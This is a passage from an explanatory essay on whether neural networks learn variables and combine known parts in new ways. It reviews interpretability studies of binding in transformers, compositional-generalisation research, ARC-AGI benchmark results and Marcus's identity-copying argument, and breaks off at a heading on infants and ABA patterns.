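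Keeping the heuristic did not hurt accuracy on the training distribution, where every program had the same length. On programs of other lengths, the network still did well when the answer was on line 2 or later, but when the answer was on line 1, accuracy dropped sharply for programs with fewer than 14 lines or more than 17. So a network with a real variable-binding mechanism failed on easy-looking programs because it relied on a heuristic. A researcher who tested only those programs might have concluded that the network had not learned variables.

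The network doesn't seem to keep a full record of the program either. Wu and colleagues trained linear probes to read the value of every variable at the end of each line. The best probe got only 31 per cent of the assigned values right and recovered the complete list 9 per cent of the time. The network might still store the information elsewhere or in another form. But the result fits the trace, in which the network moves values along chains of assignments and has no central table that it updates line by line.

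### Rules over arbitrary words in a language model

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for binding in Llama3-70B, which learned from ordinary text. They gave it two examples of a pattern and asked it to complete a third:

- lamp, fish, lamp
- cup, road, cup
- moss, key, ?

The rule here is ABA, so the answer is "moss". Under the other rule, ABB, the last two words of each example would match. Yang and colleagues filled the patterns with random tokens from the model's vocabulary, so associations between particular words could not help the model. It was right 95 per cent of the time.

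They propose that it works in three stages, each carried out by a different set of attention heads.

1. In the early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* compare the last word of each example with the two before it. They record which position it matches, first or second, and mostly leave out which word it is.
2. In the middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* at the end of the prompt gather these records from the examples and predict which position the missing word should match.
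3. In later layers, *retrieval heads* go to that position in the unfinished example and copy the word there.

In the last stage, dereferencing, the retrieval heads use a variable to get its value. Here the variable is "the first word of this example", and its value for this prompt is "moss".

To test the proposal, we have to tell a head that carries "first position" apart from a head that carries "moss". An ordinary swap between two prompts might change both together, so Yang and colleagues designed pairs of prompts that change only one. The first pair has the same answer but a different rule:

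| | Example 1 | Example 2 | To complete | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (ABA) | lamp, fish, lamp | cup, road, cup | moss, key | moss |
| Source (ABB) | fish, lamp, lamp | road, cup, cup | key, moss | moss |

If a head carries the word "moss", copying its output from the source to the base changes nothing, because the head carries "moss" in both. If the head carries the word's position, the copied output means "second position". The second word in the base is "key", so the model should answer "key", which is wrong for both prompts.

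In the other pair, both prompts follow ABA, but one ends with "moss, key" and the other with "key, moss", so the answers differ. Here a head that carries the position has no effect, while a head that carries the word changes the answer.

For each head, Yang and colleagues measured how far the swap moved the model towards the predicted word. Suppose "moss" scores 9 and "key" scores 6 before the swap, and 7 and 8 afterwards. "Key" has gone from 3 points behind to 1 point ahead, so the effect is 4. The position had its effect in the early layers, at the last word of each example, and then in the middle layers, at the end of the prompt. The word had its effect later, also at the end of the prompt. This order matches the three stages. Only a small share of the model's heads had large effects.

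Yang and colleagues also removed heads, starting with those that had the largest effects. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero for all three types. When they started instead with the heads that had the smallest effects in the same layers, they had to remove nearly all the model's heads to do the same damage. The model therefore needs these heads for the task, though they tested the swaps on only 20 prompts and the removals on another 20.

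The symbolic induction heads appear to be distinct from ordinary induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. Heads' scores on the two types were only weakly correlated (0.13). Symbolic induction scores correlated much more strongly (0.82) with scores for producing "function vectors", which are representations of the task that a prompt demonstrates.

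The positions in this task approximately meet the conditions for a variable, since they can hold almost any word and the swaps have the predicted effects. But the outputs of the heads in the first two stages still contain some information about the particular words, so the model doesn't treat all values exactly alike. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others. This remaining word information resembles the leakage in Smolensky's scheme, where reading one role returned some of another role's filler. The experiment is also narrow, since the model only had to choose between two positions.

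### Binding IDs

Most text doesn't come in triples, so a language model needs a more general way to link the names and facts in it. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in France's capital and Bob in Thailand's, and asked which city Bob lives in. They proposed that the model gives Alice and France one internal mark, which they call a binding ID, and gives Bob and Thailand another. To answer the question, the model would find Bob's binding ID, look for the country with the same ID and give its capital.

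The marks seem to work by simple addition:

activation at a country = vector for the country + vector for the mark

The same holds for names. In an earlier example, adding vectors lost the relation between the duck and the capybara because both animals went into a single sum. Here each word has its own residual stream, so the model never has to separate France from Thailand.

If the formula is right, we can change who lives where without altering the names or the countries. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two marks by averaging over 500 texts. They added it at France and subtracted it at Thailand, which should exchange the marks. In LLaMA-30B, accuracy judged by the original text fell from at least 99 per cent to at most 3 per cent, as we would expect if the model now placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Exchanging the marks on the names had the same effect.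 Exchanging both should leave the pairs as they were, and accuracy stayed at 97 per cent or above. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

Binding IDs are also fairly independent of subject matter. Feng and Steinhardt removed them from texts with three people and three countries, which reduced accuracy to chance, about 33 per cent. They then added binding IDs estimated from other tasks. Accuracy rose to 80 per cent with IDs from a task about fruit, 71 per cent with IDs from a task about coloured shapes, and only 47 per cent with IDs from short biographies, compared with 88 per cent with IDs from the original task.

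This is strong evidence for binding, because the intervention changed only the link and neither of the things it joins. "Alice's country" can have any country as its value, and the model uses the same matching procedure for all of them. However, the marks are continuous. Mixtures of marks often work as new marks, but the model confuses two marks that are too close together. Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in all the sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA models they tried, though they found a different mechanism in at least one question-answering task. The texts had only two or three pairs, far fewer than a long document might contain.

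### Position, word and pointer

The mark a pair gets seems to depend on the order in which the pairs appear. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024), Dai, Heinzerling and Inui found a small set of directions that mainly encode whether a pair came first, second, third and so on. Changing the activations along these directions changed which attribute the model linked to which entity. This is compatible with Feng and Steinhardt's earlier finding that changing the apparent positions of the words inside the model had little effect on its answers. They moved words that already had their marks, and a mark can record that a pair came second and still work after the pair has moved.

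Order is a workable label for three pairs but a poor one for twenty. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that language models combine it with two other signals. To separate the three, they used pairs of texts like these:

- Base: Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- Source: Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

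They copied the activations at the end of the source into the base, at the point just before the model retrieves its answer. Each signal predicts a different result:

| Signal | What it carries from the source | Answer in the base |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second pair | jam |
| Lexical | the word "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "pie" | pie |

If the swap had no effect, the answer would still be "tea".

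A transformer needs something like the seemingly redundant reflexive signal because attention only moves information forwards. In "Tim loves tea", the model can copy "Tim" to the position of "tea", so it can answer "What does Tim love?" by searching for his name. To answer "Who loves tea?", it has to get a pointer to Tim from later in the text and use it to find his name, because it can't copy "tea" back to "Tim".

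A pointer to "pie" is hard to distinguish from the answer "pie" itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore repeated the swap with a source whose answer, "cod", did not occur in the base. If the swap copied the answer itself, the model should output "cod". It didn't, which suggests that the swap copied a pointer to a word that wasn't in the base. When they made the swap one layer later, after retrieval, the model output "cod", so it can output a word that is missing from the base.

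With 20 groups of entities, position alone controlled the answer near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of the answers after a swap, and many of the others came from nearby groups. Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the signals in a formula that gives each group i a score:

score(i) = positional weight × bell curve around the position indicated + lexical weight, if i is the group the word indicates + reflexive weight, if i is the group the pointer indicates

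The bell curve is wider for positions in the middle of the list. The formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the output of a small Gemma model, where 1 means that the two sets of probabilities are identical. A formula that used only the exact position scored 0.44, which is worse than treating all the groups as equally likely (0.50). Nine models from three families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

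The positional signal fits the conditions for a variable less well than the lexical and reflexive signals do. It takes many values, and changing it changes the answer, but the model reads "second" much more precisely than "eleventh", whereas a computer reads memory address 11 as well as address 2. The lexical and reflexive signals pick out a single group more sharply, although their strength also depends on where the group is in the list. Altogether, this looks like imprecise variable binding. It is not a heuristic in the sense of relying on a regularity that holds for only some texts, but a user who asks about the eleventh person on a list might not be able to tell it from one.

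### Letters with no fixed meaning

In all these studies, the values were words or digits whose embeddings the model had already learned. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) removed that help by training small transformers on facts such as "tm = t", where each letter stood for an element of a mathematical group and its meaning changed from one sequence to the next. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements to get an element of the set, like the hours on a clock under addition. One element, the identity, leaves the others unchanged, as 0 does in addition.

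Suppose the letters m, t, k and r stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a four-hour clock. The network isn't given these values, but it has been shown that tm = t, tt = k and tr = m. It has to complete "tk =". In a group, combining t with different elements always gives different results, so the answer can't be t, k or m. That leaves r, which is right, since 1 + 2 = 3.

The main network Todd and colleagues studied had four layers and saw up to 200 facts in a sequence. It got nearly everything right when the sequence contained many facts, even if it could not copy the answer from an earlier fact. It also did almost perfectly on groups of eight elements that had not appeared in training. It didn't place letters on circles, as the modular addition network did with numbers, and it couldn't have learned fixed positions for them, because their meanings kept changing. Todd and colleagues identified several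 methods instead:

- It copied the answer if the same fact had already appeared.
- If it had seen ab but not ba, it copied the answer to ab.
- If one of the two letters was the identity, it gave the other.
- It eliminated answers, as in the example above.

The third method needs two attention heads. One raises the scores of both letters in the question, and the other lowers the score of the letter that earlier facts have shown to be the identity.

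For elimination, Todd and colleagues found one part of the activations that carried the letters in the group and another that carried the letters to rule out. When they swapped only the first part between sequences, the network gave the answer predicted from the new group and the old exclusions 99.8 per cent of the time. The two sets of letters are good candidates for variables, because each can contain any letters and the network always subtracts the second from the first.

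The second copying method is a heuristic, though. On a clock, ab always equals ba, but the training data also included groups of a polygon's rotations and reflections, where the order can matter. More than 97 per cent of the time, the head that does the copying supports whatever answer it attends to, even when that answer is wrong. The network also got only about 60 per cent of problems right when they required combining several facts in sequence, such as working out a(bc) from (ab)c. It used general operations that worked on arbitrary symbols alongside rules that held for only some groups.

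### Joining binding to addition

The algebra network found answers without determining what number a letter stood for, but the task in *Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) requires both binding and calculation. There are 12 variables, and sums wrap round to 0 at 59. For example, a sequence might assign 17 to f and 42 to a, then ask for f + 19. The answer is 36, while a + 19 would be 61, which wraps round to 2.

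Exoo and colleagues found that a transformer with two layers and one attention head per layer used the same circuit to add two numbers, a number and a variable, or two variables, rather than a separate rule for each. In the first layer, attention copies each variable's name to the number that follows it, and copies the two items to be added to the equals sign at the end. In the second layer, the equals sign attends to the number with the matching variable name, or directly to the number if it is already in the sum. The layer's multilayer perceptron then receives the two numbers and adds them using sines and cosines.

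When Exoo and colleagues ran the addition circuit by itself, it added 99.94 per cent of the 3,481 possible pairs correctly. The activations entering the circuit were nearly identical whether the same sum was written with or without variables. By the time the network adds, it has effectively replaced a variable such as "f" with its value, such as 17.

The training data excluded about 30 per cent of the pairs of numbers in every form. If 1 + 3 was missing, so was c + 3 when c was 1. Certain variables also never appeared in certain positions in the sum during training. The network still got 99.4 per cent of the missing pairs right and 99.6 per cent of the sums with variables in new positions.

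The network learned to add before it learned to bind variables. For a long time it failed completely on sums of two variables with b in the second place, because attention to b was too weak. In another run, k caused a similar problem. At that stage the networks would have failed the condition that the same operation must work for every variable, though they later passed it. Exoo and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified network that can already add, a step of gradient descent on sums with one variable mainly strengthens the match between that variable and its assignment. This bears directly on the sceptic's premise about gradient descent, although the proof assumes most of the circuit is already in place.

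Of these studies, *Assign and Add* gives the clearest example of a value passing from a variable to a general operation. Its evidence comes mainly from reading the weights and running parts of the network separately, so it provides less direct evidence from swaps than the other studies do. The operation also has the same limit as in the original modular addition network, since the network cannot represent a sixtieth number.

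### Did the tasks make binding inevitable?

These researchers may have found variables because they designed tasks that are hard to do without them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that models found shortcuts in early experiments with fewer distractors, shorter chains or more uniform sampling, so the researchers changed the programs until the shortcuts stopped working. To generalise to the remaining pairs, Exoo and colleagues' network needed about a quarter of all pairs in training, and roughly one sum of two variables for every five sums of plain numbers. With less, the same architecture and training method did not generalise fully.

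This is a good objection to the claim that transformers usually learn variables, but it does little to rule out Wu and colleagues' network as a counterexample to the sceptical argument. Sceptics argue that gradient descent yields *only* memorised answers and heuristics, and a task that rewards variables is the right place to test that claim. Gradient descent produced the network's binding mechanism from programs and their answers, without anyone building it in or specifying which heads to use.

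Evidence from the language models is less open to the worry about artificial training data, because they learned from general text. Keeping track of who did what also helps a model predict such text, but nobody adjusted the text until shortcuts failed. The experiments on these models still used artificial prompts, and Yang and colleagues analysed only prompts that the model answered correctly. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also put filler sentences between the groups. The mixture of signals changed little at first, even when the text became ten times longer. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical signal weakened and the positional one almost disappeared for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this may be why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

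Smaller models can fail at much easier tasks. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) tested three models on texts that said where two people live and then asked about one of them. Pythia 1B named the right city 49 per cent of the time, OLMo 1B 79 per cent and OLMoE 91 per cent. OLMoE has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion at a time. The study also found that choosing heads by what they attend to can easily pick out the wrong ones. After filtering out heads that mostly attend to the start of the text, removing the top remaining heads in Pythia reduced its accuracy to 33 per cent. The same procedure in another of the models selected five heads whose removal made almost no difference. Claims about binding circuits therefore need interventions like those Yang and colleagues used. A circuit found in one model also may not exist in another.

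Even if these models bind values to names, they may not reason well with them. A model could retrieve every number in a word problem correctly and then add the wrong ones because the wording resembles a more familiar problem. The interventions on the language models tested only whether they could find the right word or city, not what they would do with it next.

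## Whether networks can combine known parts in new ways

Suppose every instruction in a small language fills four slots: an actor, an action, an object and a place. If each slot has ten possible values, there are 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 instructions. A network that stored each one separately would need 10,000 entries. A network with one representation for each value in each slot needs only 40 representations, plus some way of combining them. Adding an eleventh action to this second network takes one more representation and makes 1,000 more instructions possible.

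Such a network could answer instructions that never occurred in training, and it might need very few examples. Suppose each part is worth a certain number of points and the answer is the total. There are then 40 unknown numbers, but three are redundant because we could, for example, raise every actor by a point and lower every place by a point without changing any total. So 37 well-chosen examples determine the other 9,963 answers. But a network could reach the same low training loss by just storing the 37 totals.

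An instruction can be unfamiliar in several ways. "The nurse hides the coin in the attic" is a new combination if training included all four parts but never together. Six such sentences in a row may be longer than anything in training, so the network has to repeat a familiar step more times. "The nurse hides the glork" contains a new part, for which the network has learned no useful embedding. A network that handles one kind of unfamiliar instruction may fail on another. Wu and colleagues' networks handled variable-number combinations left out of training, but their main network failed on some programs of unfamiliar length. New combinations are the most direct test of whether a network reuses parts, because the training data contained every part it needs.

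### What a network can do by adding

*When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) derives mathematically how kernel models handle new combinations. In these simplified networks, the internal features are fixed and training changes only the final weights. Very wide networks and networks that start with large weights behave roughly like this, because their features hardly change during training.

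A kernel model's output for a new input is a weighted sum over the training examples, with each example counting in proportion to its similarity to the new input. Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that this similarity depends only on how many parts the two inputs share. A red circle is then as similar to a blue circle as to a red square.

Take inputs with two slots. No training example shares both parts with a new combination, or it wouldn't be new. So each example affects the answer through the first part, through the second part, or through a baseline that is the same for every input. If we collect the terms, the answer to a new combination of a and b is

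answer(a, b) = contribution of a + contribution of b

When inputs have more slots, the model can also use smaller combinations from training. If the training data included the pairs a-b and a-c, the model can add a contribution for each pair when a, b and c first occur together. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this conjunction-wise additivity.

Many useful tasks fit the formula. A model can learn to add hidden values, or to determine which of two items ranks higher by subtracting one rank from the other. It can compute "and" by checking whether the total is high enough. But it can't always determine whether two items belong to the same group.

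Suppose A, B and C are on one team and D, E and F on the other, and the answer should be +1 for teammates and −1 for opponents. Training leaves out four pairs, but the rest are enough for a person to work out the teams:

| New pair | Right answer | What the model adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, C | +1 | A first + C second |
| D, F | +1 | D first + F second |
| A, F | −1 | A first + F second |
| D, C | −1 | D first + C second |

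The top two rows use the same four contributions as the bottom two, so each pair of rows must have the same combined total, as with the votes for odd and even sums. But the correct totals are 2 and −2. Exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two statements is true, has the same structure, with true and false in place of the teams. The model can still learn every training pair perfectly by storing a separate correction for each one, but those corrections don't help with pairs it hasn't seen.

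Even when adding is the right method, a model that also stores corrections for particular pairs can get new pairs wrong. In one of Lippl and Stachenfeld's tasks, each of two slots holds one of nine symbols worth −4 to 4, and the answer is the sum. Training includes only the 17 pairs in which at least one symbol is worth 0. Suppose the model has a unit for each symbol in each slot and a unit for each pair. Gradient descent that starts from zero weights finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. For the pair (3, 0), which should give 3, it therefore puts 1.5 on the symbol worth 3 and 1.5 on the pair, because 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5, while putting the full 3 on either one would give 3² = 9. It likewise splits the 4 in (0, 4) into 2 and 2. For the new pair (3, 4), only the symbols contribute, so the model answers 3.5 instead of 7.

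If training also includes every pair that contains a −1 or a 1, each symbol occurs with at least three partners. This favours attributing more of the value to the individual symbol, and the answer to (3, 4) rises to 5.25. Lippl and Stachenfeld call the shortfall a memorisation leak. They also found it in ordinary image-recognition networks trained to add values assigned to handwritten digits. These networks' answers to new pairs were too small but nearly proportional to the right ones, and more training pairs reduced the error.

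Correlations in the training data cause another failure. In a task with three slots, a context cue determines which of two features decides the answer. A model can solve the task by adding a contribution for each pairing of context and feature. But in the hardest version, the cue alone predicts two thirds of the training answers. Kernel models often relied on that shortcut, and the image networks did worse than chance on the new combinations.

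The limit on adding holds only if the features stay fixed. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained networks with one internal layer of 1,000 units on the team task, changing only the size of the starting weights. With large starting weights, the networks failed on new pairs, as the theory predicts. With very small ones, they succeeded. Those networks developed units with identical weights for teammates, so a unit that had learned to respond to A with B and B with C also responded to A with C. The architecture and training pairs therefore did not by themselves determine whether a network learned the teams.

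This limit applies to one way of training, not to gradient descent in general. It is unknown how far the theory applies to large language models, because Lippl and Stachenfeld didn't test any, and their predictions for image networks were right about the direction of effects but not their exact size.

### SCAN and practice at combining

The best-known behavioural test, SCAN, predates this theory. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published it in 2018. It contains about 20,000 instructions such as "walk left", each paired with the sequence of actions that carries it out. In its most quoted version, networks train on "walk twice", "look twice" and many longer instructions, but see "jump" only by itself. The test uses instructions such as "jump twice". The recurrent networks Lake and Baroni tried were nearly perfect when the instructions were split randomly between training and test, but got only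 about 1.2 per cent right on the "jump" version, according to Russin and colleagues. People do well on a similar task.

The result shows more about the assumptions built into those networks than about what any network can represent, though it is often cited as evidence that networks lack systematicity. Nothing in the training data shows that "jump" combines with "twice" in the way "walk" does, and the networks lacked the assumption people make that it will. Later researchers raised the score to 78.4 per cent by changing the architecture so that one stream of processing chose which word to attend to and another translated that word into an action. A similar design with added noise reached 98.8 per cent. More data of the same kind helped less. *-CFQ* (2020) varied the amount of training data on a question-answering task and found that extra examples helped, but new combinations remained difficult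 at every size.

In 2023, Lake and Baroni tried meta-learning, which trains a network on many small learning problems. Each problem gave a transformer a few examples from a new miniature grammar and asked it to interpret an unseen combination. For instance, it might see examples of "dax", "flug" and "flug twice", then have to interpret "dax twice". After training on many such problems, the transformer was nearly perfect on new problems of the same type, with no further changes to its weights. It had learned the assumption that the earlier networks lacked without having it built into its architecture.

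But the network couldn't handle new types of problem. Russin and colleagues point out that each query was out of distribution relative to the examples in its own problem, but the problem itself was of a familiar type. They suggest that human ability might have the same limit, and that evolution and earlier experience make some types of problem familiar to us. That is possible, but it makes the claim about people harder to test, because we'd need a kind of combining that neither evolution nor experience had prepared them for.

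Russin and colleagues also think that predicting ordinary text gives a language model similar practice. When researchers gave GPT-3 a few SCAN examples and tested it on new combinations, it got 16.7 per cent right with a standard prompt. It got 99.7 per cent right when the prompt put easier examples before harder ones and encouraged it to work through intermediate steps. The weights were the same, so the low score underestimated what the model could do. But the word "jump" was hardly new to GPT-3, and its training text probably included "jump twice", so this test was easier than the one the networks failed in 2018.

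### What a composition costs to learn

A network may eventually learn a combined task without reusing what it learned from the simpler tasks. *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms* (Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues, 2024) tested for this by counting the training examples that networks needed. The networks used the LLaMA architecture and were trained from random weights on several simple tasks and one task that combined them. If they reused what they had learned, the combined task should have needed few examples beyond those for the simple tasks.

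One combined task used sequences such as "ab xy ab4fq wv7ql". The words come in pairs, a main word and its neighbour. The task is to start at "ab", find the next main word that begins with those two letters, "ab4fq", and output its neighbour, "wv7ql". In longer sequences, the chain continues to the main word that begins with "fq", and so on. The simple tasks were copying a sequence, copying it backwards, following the chain without the neighbours, and following it while writing out both words of each pair. Together they covered every operation the combined task needed.

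The networks learned all four simple tasks, but they needed about a million examples to learn the task that combined them, roughly ten times as many as for all the simple tasks together. Leaving the simple tasks out of training made little difference. On three other combined tasks, including multiplying long numbers, the networks also needed more examples than it took to learn all the parts from scratch.

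This is strong evidence against reuse during training, though it doesn't show that the finished networks had no reusable parts. Thomm and colleagues found that a network already trained on the combined task learned one of its simple tasks faster than before, and they suggest that the solution may be partly compositional even if the learning wasn't. They also trained a smaller network with extra error signals that trained its middle layers to find the words needed along the way. It learned the task from 300,000 examples, while the larger network got nothing right after the same number without those signals. The architecture could therefore carry out the task, so at least some of the difficulty came from the training signal.

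Each experiment had only one combined task, so the design did little to encourage the networks to share operations. A network could learn that task separately with one more set of weights. With thousands of combinations, learning each one separately would take far more weights than reusing the parts, and a preference for small weights or simple solutions might then favour reuse. Networks have been better at combining known parts in experiments with many combinations.

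### More examples or more combinations

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, trained multilayer perceptrons on large families of tasks. The target for each task was the output of a small network whose internal layer used a weighted sum of a few weight matrices chosen from a fixed collection. With 16 matrices and at most three per task, there are 696 possible selections, not counting the different strengths each matrix can have. Redhardt and colleagues gave the perceptron an input and a description of the task, and tested it on combinations left out of training.

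Adding separate outputs for each matrix would generally give wrong answers here, because the target network adds the matrices before it replaces negative sums with zero. If one matrix contributes −3 to a unit and another contributes 2, the sum is −1 and the unit outputs 0. Computing the outputs separately would give 0 and 2, for a total of 2.

The perceptrons did well on new combinations when they were large enough and had trained on enough different tasks. In the family with 16 matrices, their outputs accounted for at least 95 per cent of the variation in the right answers, even when the task was described only by examples. The number of training tasks they needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. These results undercut the idea that a network needs built-in slots to combine parts.

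Redhardt and colleagues also proved that a perceptron can approximate any such family with a number of units that grows in proportion to the number of matrices, while the number of combinations grows much faster. They leave open whether gradient descent will find this compact solution, so the evidence that it does comes from the experiments.

The training tasks had to include every matrix, and no group of matrices could appear only with one another. If matrices 1 to 8 never appear in the same task as matrices 9 to 16, several different rules for combining matrices across the two groups fit the training data. SCAN's "jump" caused a similar problem because it appeared in training only by itself. A few very rare matrices did harm, though a few very common ones did not.

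In the perceptrons that succeeded, a linear probe could identify from the internal activations which matrices the task used. In those that failed, deeper layers often lost this information, even when the input explicitly included it. A neatly separated input therefore isn't enough for a network to succeed, though the probes don't show that the networks used the information the probes detected.

Results from images are less favourable. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained networks to name two properties of a picture, such as shape and colour, but withheld some combinations from training. When each property had three values, and each value was paired in training with only two of the other property's three, the networks were nearly perfect on familiar combinations and much worse on the rest. For example, accuracy at naming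 handwritten digits dropped by around 78 per cent when the digits appeared in colours they had not been paired with in training. In a related test, accuracy still dropped by 60 to 80 per cent when the networks were trained on four times as many pictures of the same combinations.

Training on more varied combinations did help. When training covered over three quarters of the possible combinations, accuracy on the rest was above 90 per cent for most of the datasets. By then, the networks' vector for a picture was close to the sum of one vector for its colour and another for its shape. Uselis and colleagues proved that if the sum is exact and the colour and shape vectors are sufficiently independent, two combinations for each value are enough to label all the others correctly. With ten colours and ten shapes, that is 20 combinations out of 100. The networks needed far more because they had to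 learn the representation as well as the labels.

A robot experiment suggests that the size of the vocabulary matters too. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) trained a robot on a third of the possible verb-adjective-noun commands and tested it on the rest. The robot carried out 85.1 per cent of the new commands when there were 180 possible commands, but only 29 per cent when there were 48, although the fraction used in training was the same. In the larger vocabulary, each word appeared with more different words, which made it easier to separate its meaning from theirs.

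These experiments suggest that the variety of combinations matters more than the quantity of data, but they don't show how much variety a large language model gets. All of them controlled which combinations occurred in training, whereas nobody knows the full list of parts in ordinary text, let alone which combinations are missing.

### Games with unfamiliar rules

With current models, researchers can try to write problems that no training text contains. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI benchmarks do this with abstract puzzles that people find easy. The 2025 version, *ARC-AGI-2*, required solvers to combine several rules. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that every task was solved by at least two untrained people. But the winning entry in the 2025 competition scored 24.03 per cent, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).

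The next version, ARC-AGI-3, replaced the puzzles with small games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the leading models scored below 1 per cent when the benchmark came out in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

That score is hard to explain by memorised answers. ARC Prize measured it on games it doesn't publish, and the right action at each step depends on what has happened so far. Unless the games had leaked, a table of stored solutions would have scored close to zero. Astra found winning moves in games that weren't in its training data, which is evidence that such models can do more than repeat that data.

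Several different methods could still produce the score. Astra might bind each object to a role, such as key or obstacle, and apply general rules to whatever fills that role. It might instead have thousands of heuristics about how games usually work, try the ones that seem to fit, and drop those that fail. It could have learned these heuristics from other games in its training data, so that only their combination would be new. Both methods reuse known parts, but only the one with roles needs the kind of variables the sceptic says networks don't learn.

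The score also depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. The Standard harness, which produced the 62.7 per cent, carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between steps and condenses long histories, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 99.9 per cent, and 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning effort set to none, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and described it in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

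Part of the apparent limit on combining known parts may therefore be a limit on memory between steps. A note such as "the blue key opens the left gate" also functions partly as a variable, because it stores a link in text that the model can reread. A score for the model and harness together doesn't show how much of the binding happens in the activations. To find out, researchers would have to change the activations that seem to mark an object as a key and see whether Astra then tries to open gates with a different object.

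## How architecture, gradient descent and data decide what happens with new symbols

New symbols are harder for a network than new combinations of familiar parts, because training has never adjusted any weights in response to them. Marcus argued in 1998 that the standard networks of the time could not extend a rule to such symbols. His argument is much more precise than the claim that gradient descent yields only heuristics. To see what it establishes, we need to separate how the architecture, gradient descent and the data each affect the result of training.

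1. Many settings of the weights fit the same training data, and they can disagree about new inputs.
2. The architecture determines which functions a network can compute with few weights, and which weights have to change together.
3. The learning procedure determines which of the fitting settings training reaches.
4. The data determine which shortcuts reduce the loss and which lead to errors.
5. So whether a trained network has variables depends on all three, and "neural networks cannot learn variables" is incomplete until we specify them.

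Lippl and Stachenfeld's team task illustrates the third premise. The architecture and the training pairs stayed the same, and the size of the starting weights determined whether the network learned the teams.

The argument favours neither side, since it makes "neural networks learn variables" just as incomplete. It turns a dispute about networks in general into questions about particular kinds of network, trained in particular ways on particular data. Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, takes a similar position on what networks can represent, rejecting both the claim that multilayer perceptrons cannot represent rules and the claim that they always do.

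### Copying a digit that was always 0

Marcus asks what someone would learn from the examples 1010 → 1010, 0100 → 0100, 1110 → 1110 and 0000 → 0000. The people he asked expected 1111 to give 1111. He trained a network with four inputs, three internal units and four outputs to copy even binary numbers, which end in 0. When given 1111, the network generally output 1110.

A network without internal units shows why. Each input connects directly to each output, so every output is a weighted sum of the inputs. With backpropagation, gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. The last input is 0 in every training example, so its four outgoing weights stay at their random starting values. Marcus calls this input independence.

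Suppose the weight from the last input to the last output started at 0.1. The target for the last output is always 0 during training, so gradient descent drives the weights from the other three inputs to that output towards 0. Given 1111, the last output is then about 0 + 0 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.1, which we read as 0. The other three outputs are close to 1 if the starting weights were small, so the answer is 1110.

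To copy the last digit correctly, that weight would have to be 1. But 1, 0.1 and −5 all give the same training loss, because the weight is always multiplied by 0 during training. This is the simplest case of the first premise. Weight decay would not help, since it would pull the weight towards 0 rather than 1.

Internal units don't solve the problem, because training adjusts the weights into the last output using only that output's error. Marcus calls this output independence. The outputs do influence one another indirectly, since the error from each one changes the internal units they share. But the weights from those units to each output are still trained separately, and the last output's weights are only ever trained to produce 0.

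Marcus also trained larger networks on ten-digit binary numbers. A network trained on all 1,024 numbers learned to copy every one, so weights that copy them all exist and gradient descent can find them. A network trained only on the even numbers did not learn to copy the odd ones. Changing the learning rate, the number of internal units, the number of layers or the order of the examples did not change this result.

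This can happen even when the last input isn't completely unfamiliar. In another experiment, Marcus added an input that indicated whether the network should copy a number or invert it, turning each 1 into a 0 and each 0 into a 1. He trained the network to invert all 16 four-digit binary numbers but to copy only the even ones. It still failed to copy 1111, although its last input had often been 1 during inversion training.

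In the training data, the last digit of a copied number is never 1, so 1110 is a reasonable inference. Marcus doesn't think it is a mistake in any absolute sense, but he points out that people make a different inference.

A network with a different architecture can learn to copy any number from very few examples, as people do. It has one input unit that can hold any number, connected to one output unit by a single weight. Training on 2 → 2 and 3 → 3 moves the weight to 1, after which the network copies 50 or 1,000 equally well, because every number uses the same weight. However, such a network can't learn an arbitrary mapping, such as from each person's position in a directory to their telephone number. Marcus regards the network as a small implementation of a variable with a copying operation.

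### Infants and ABA patterns

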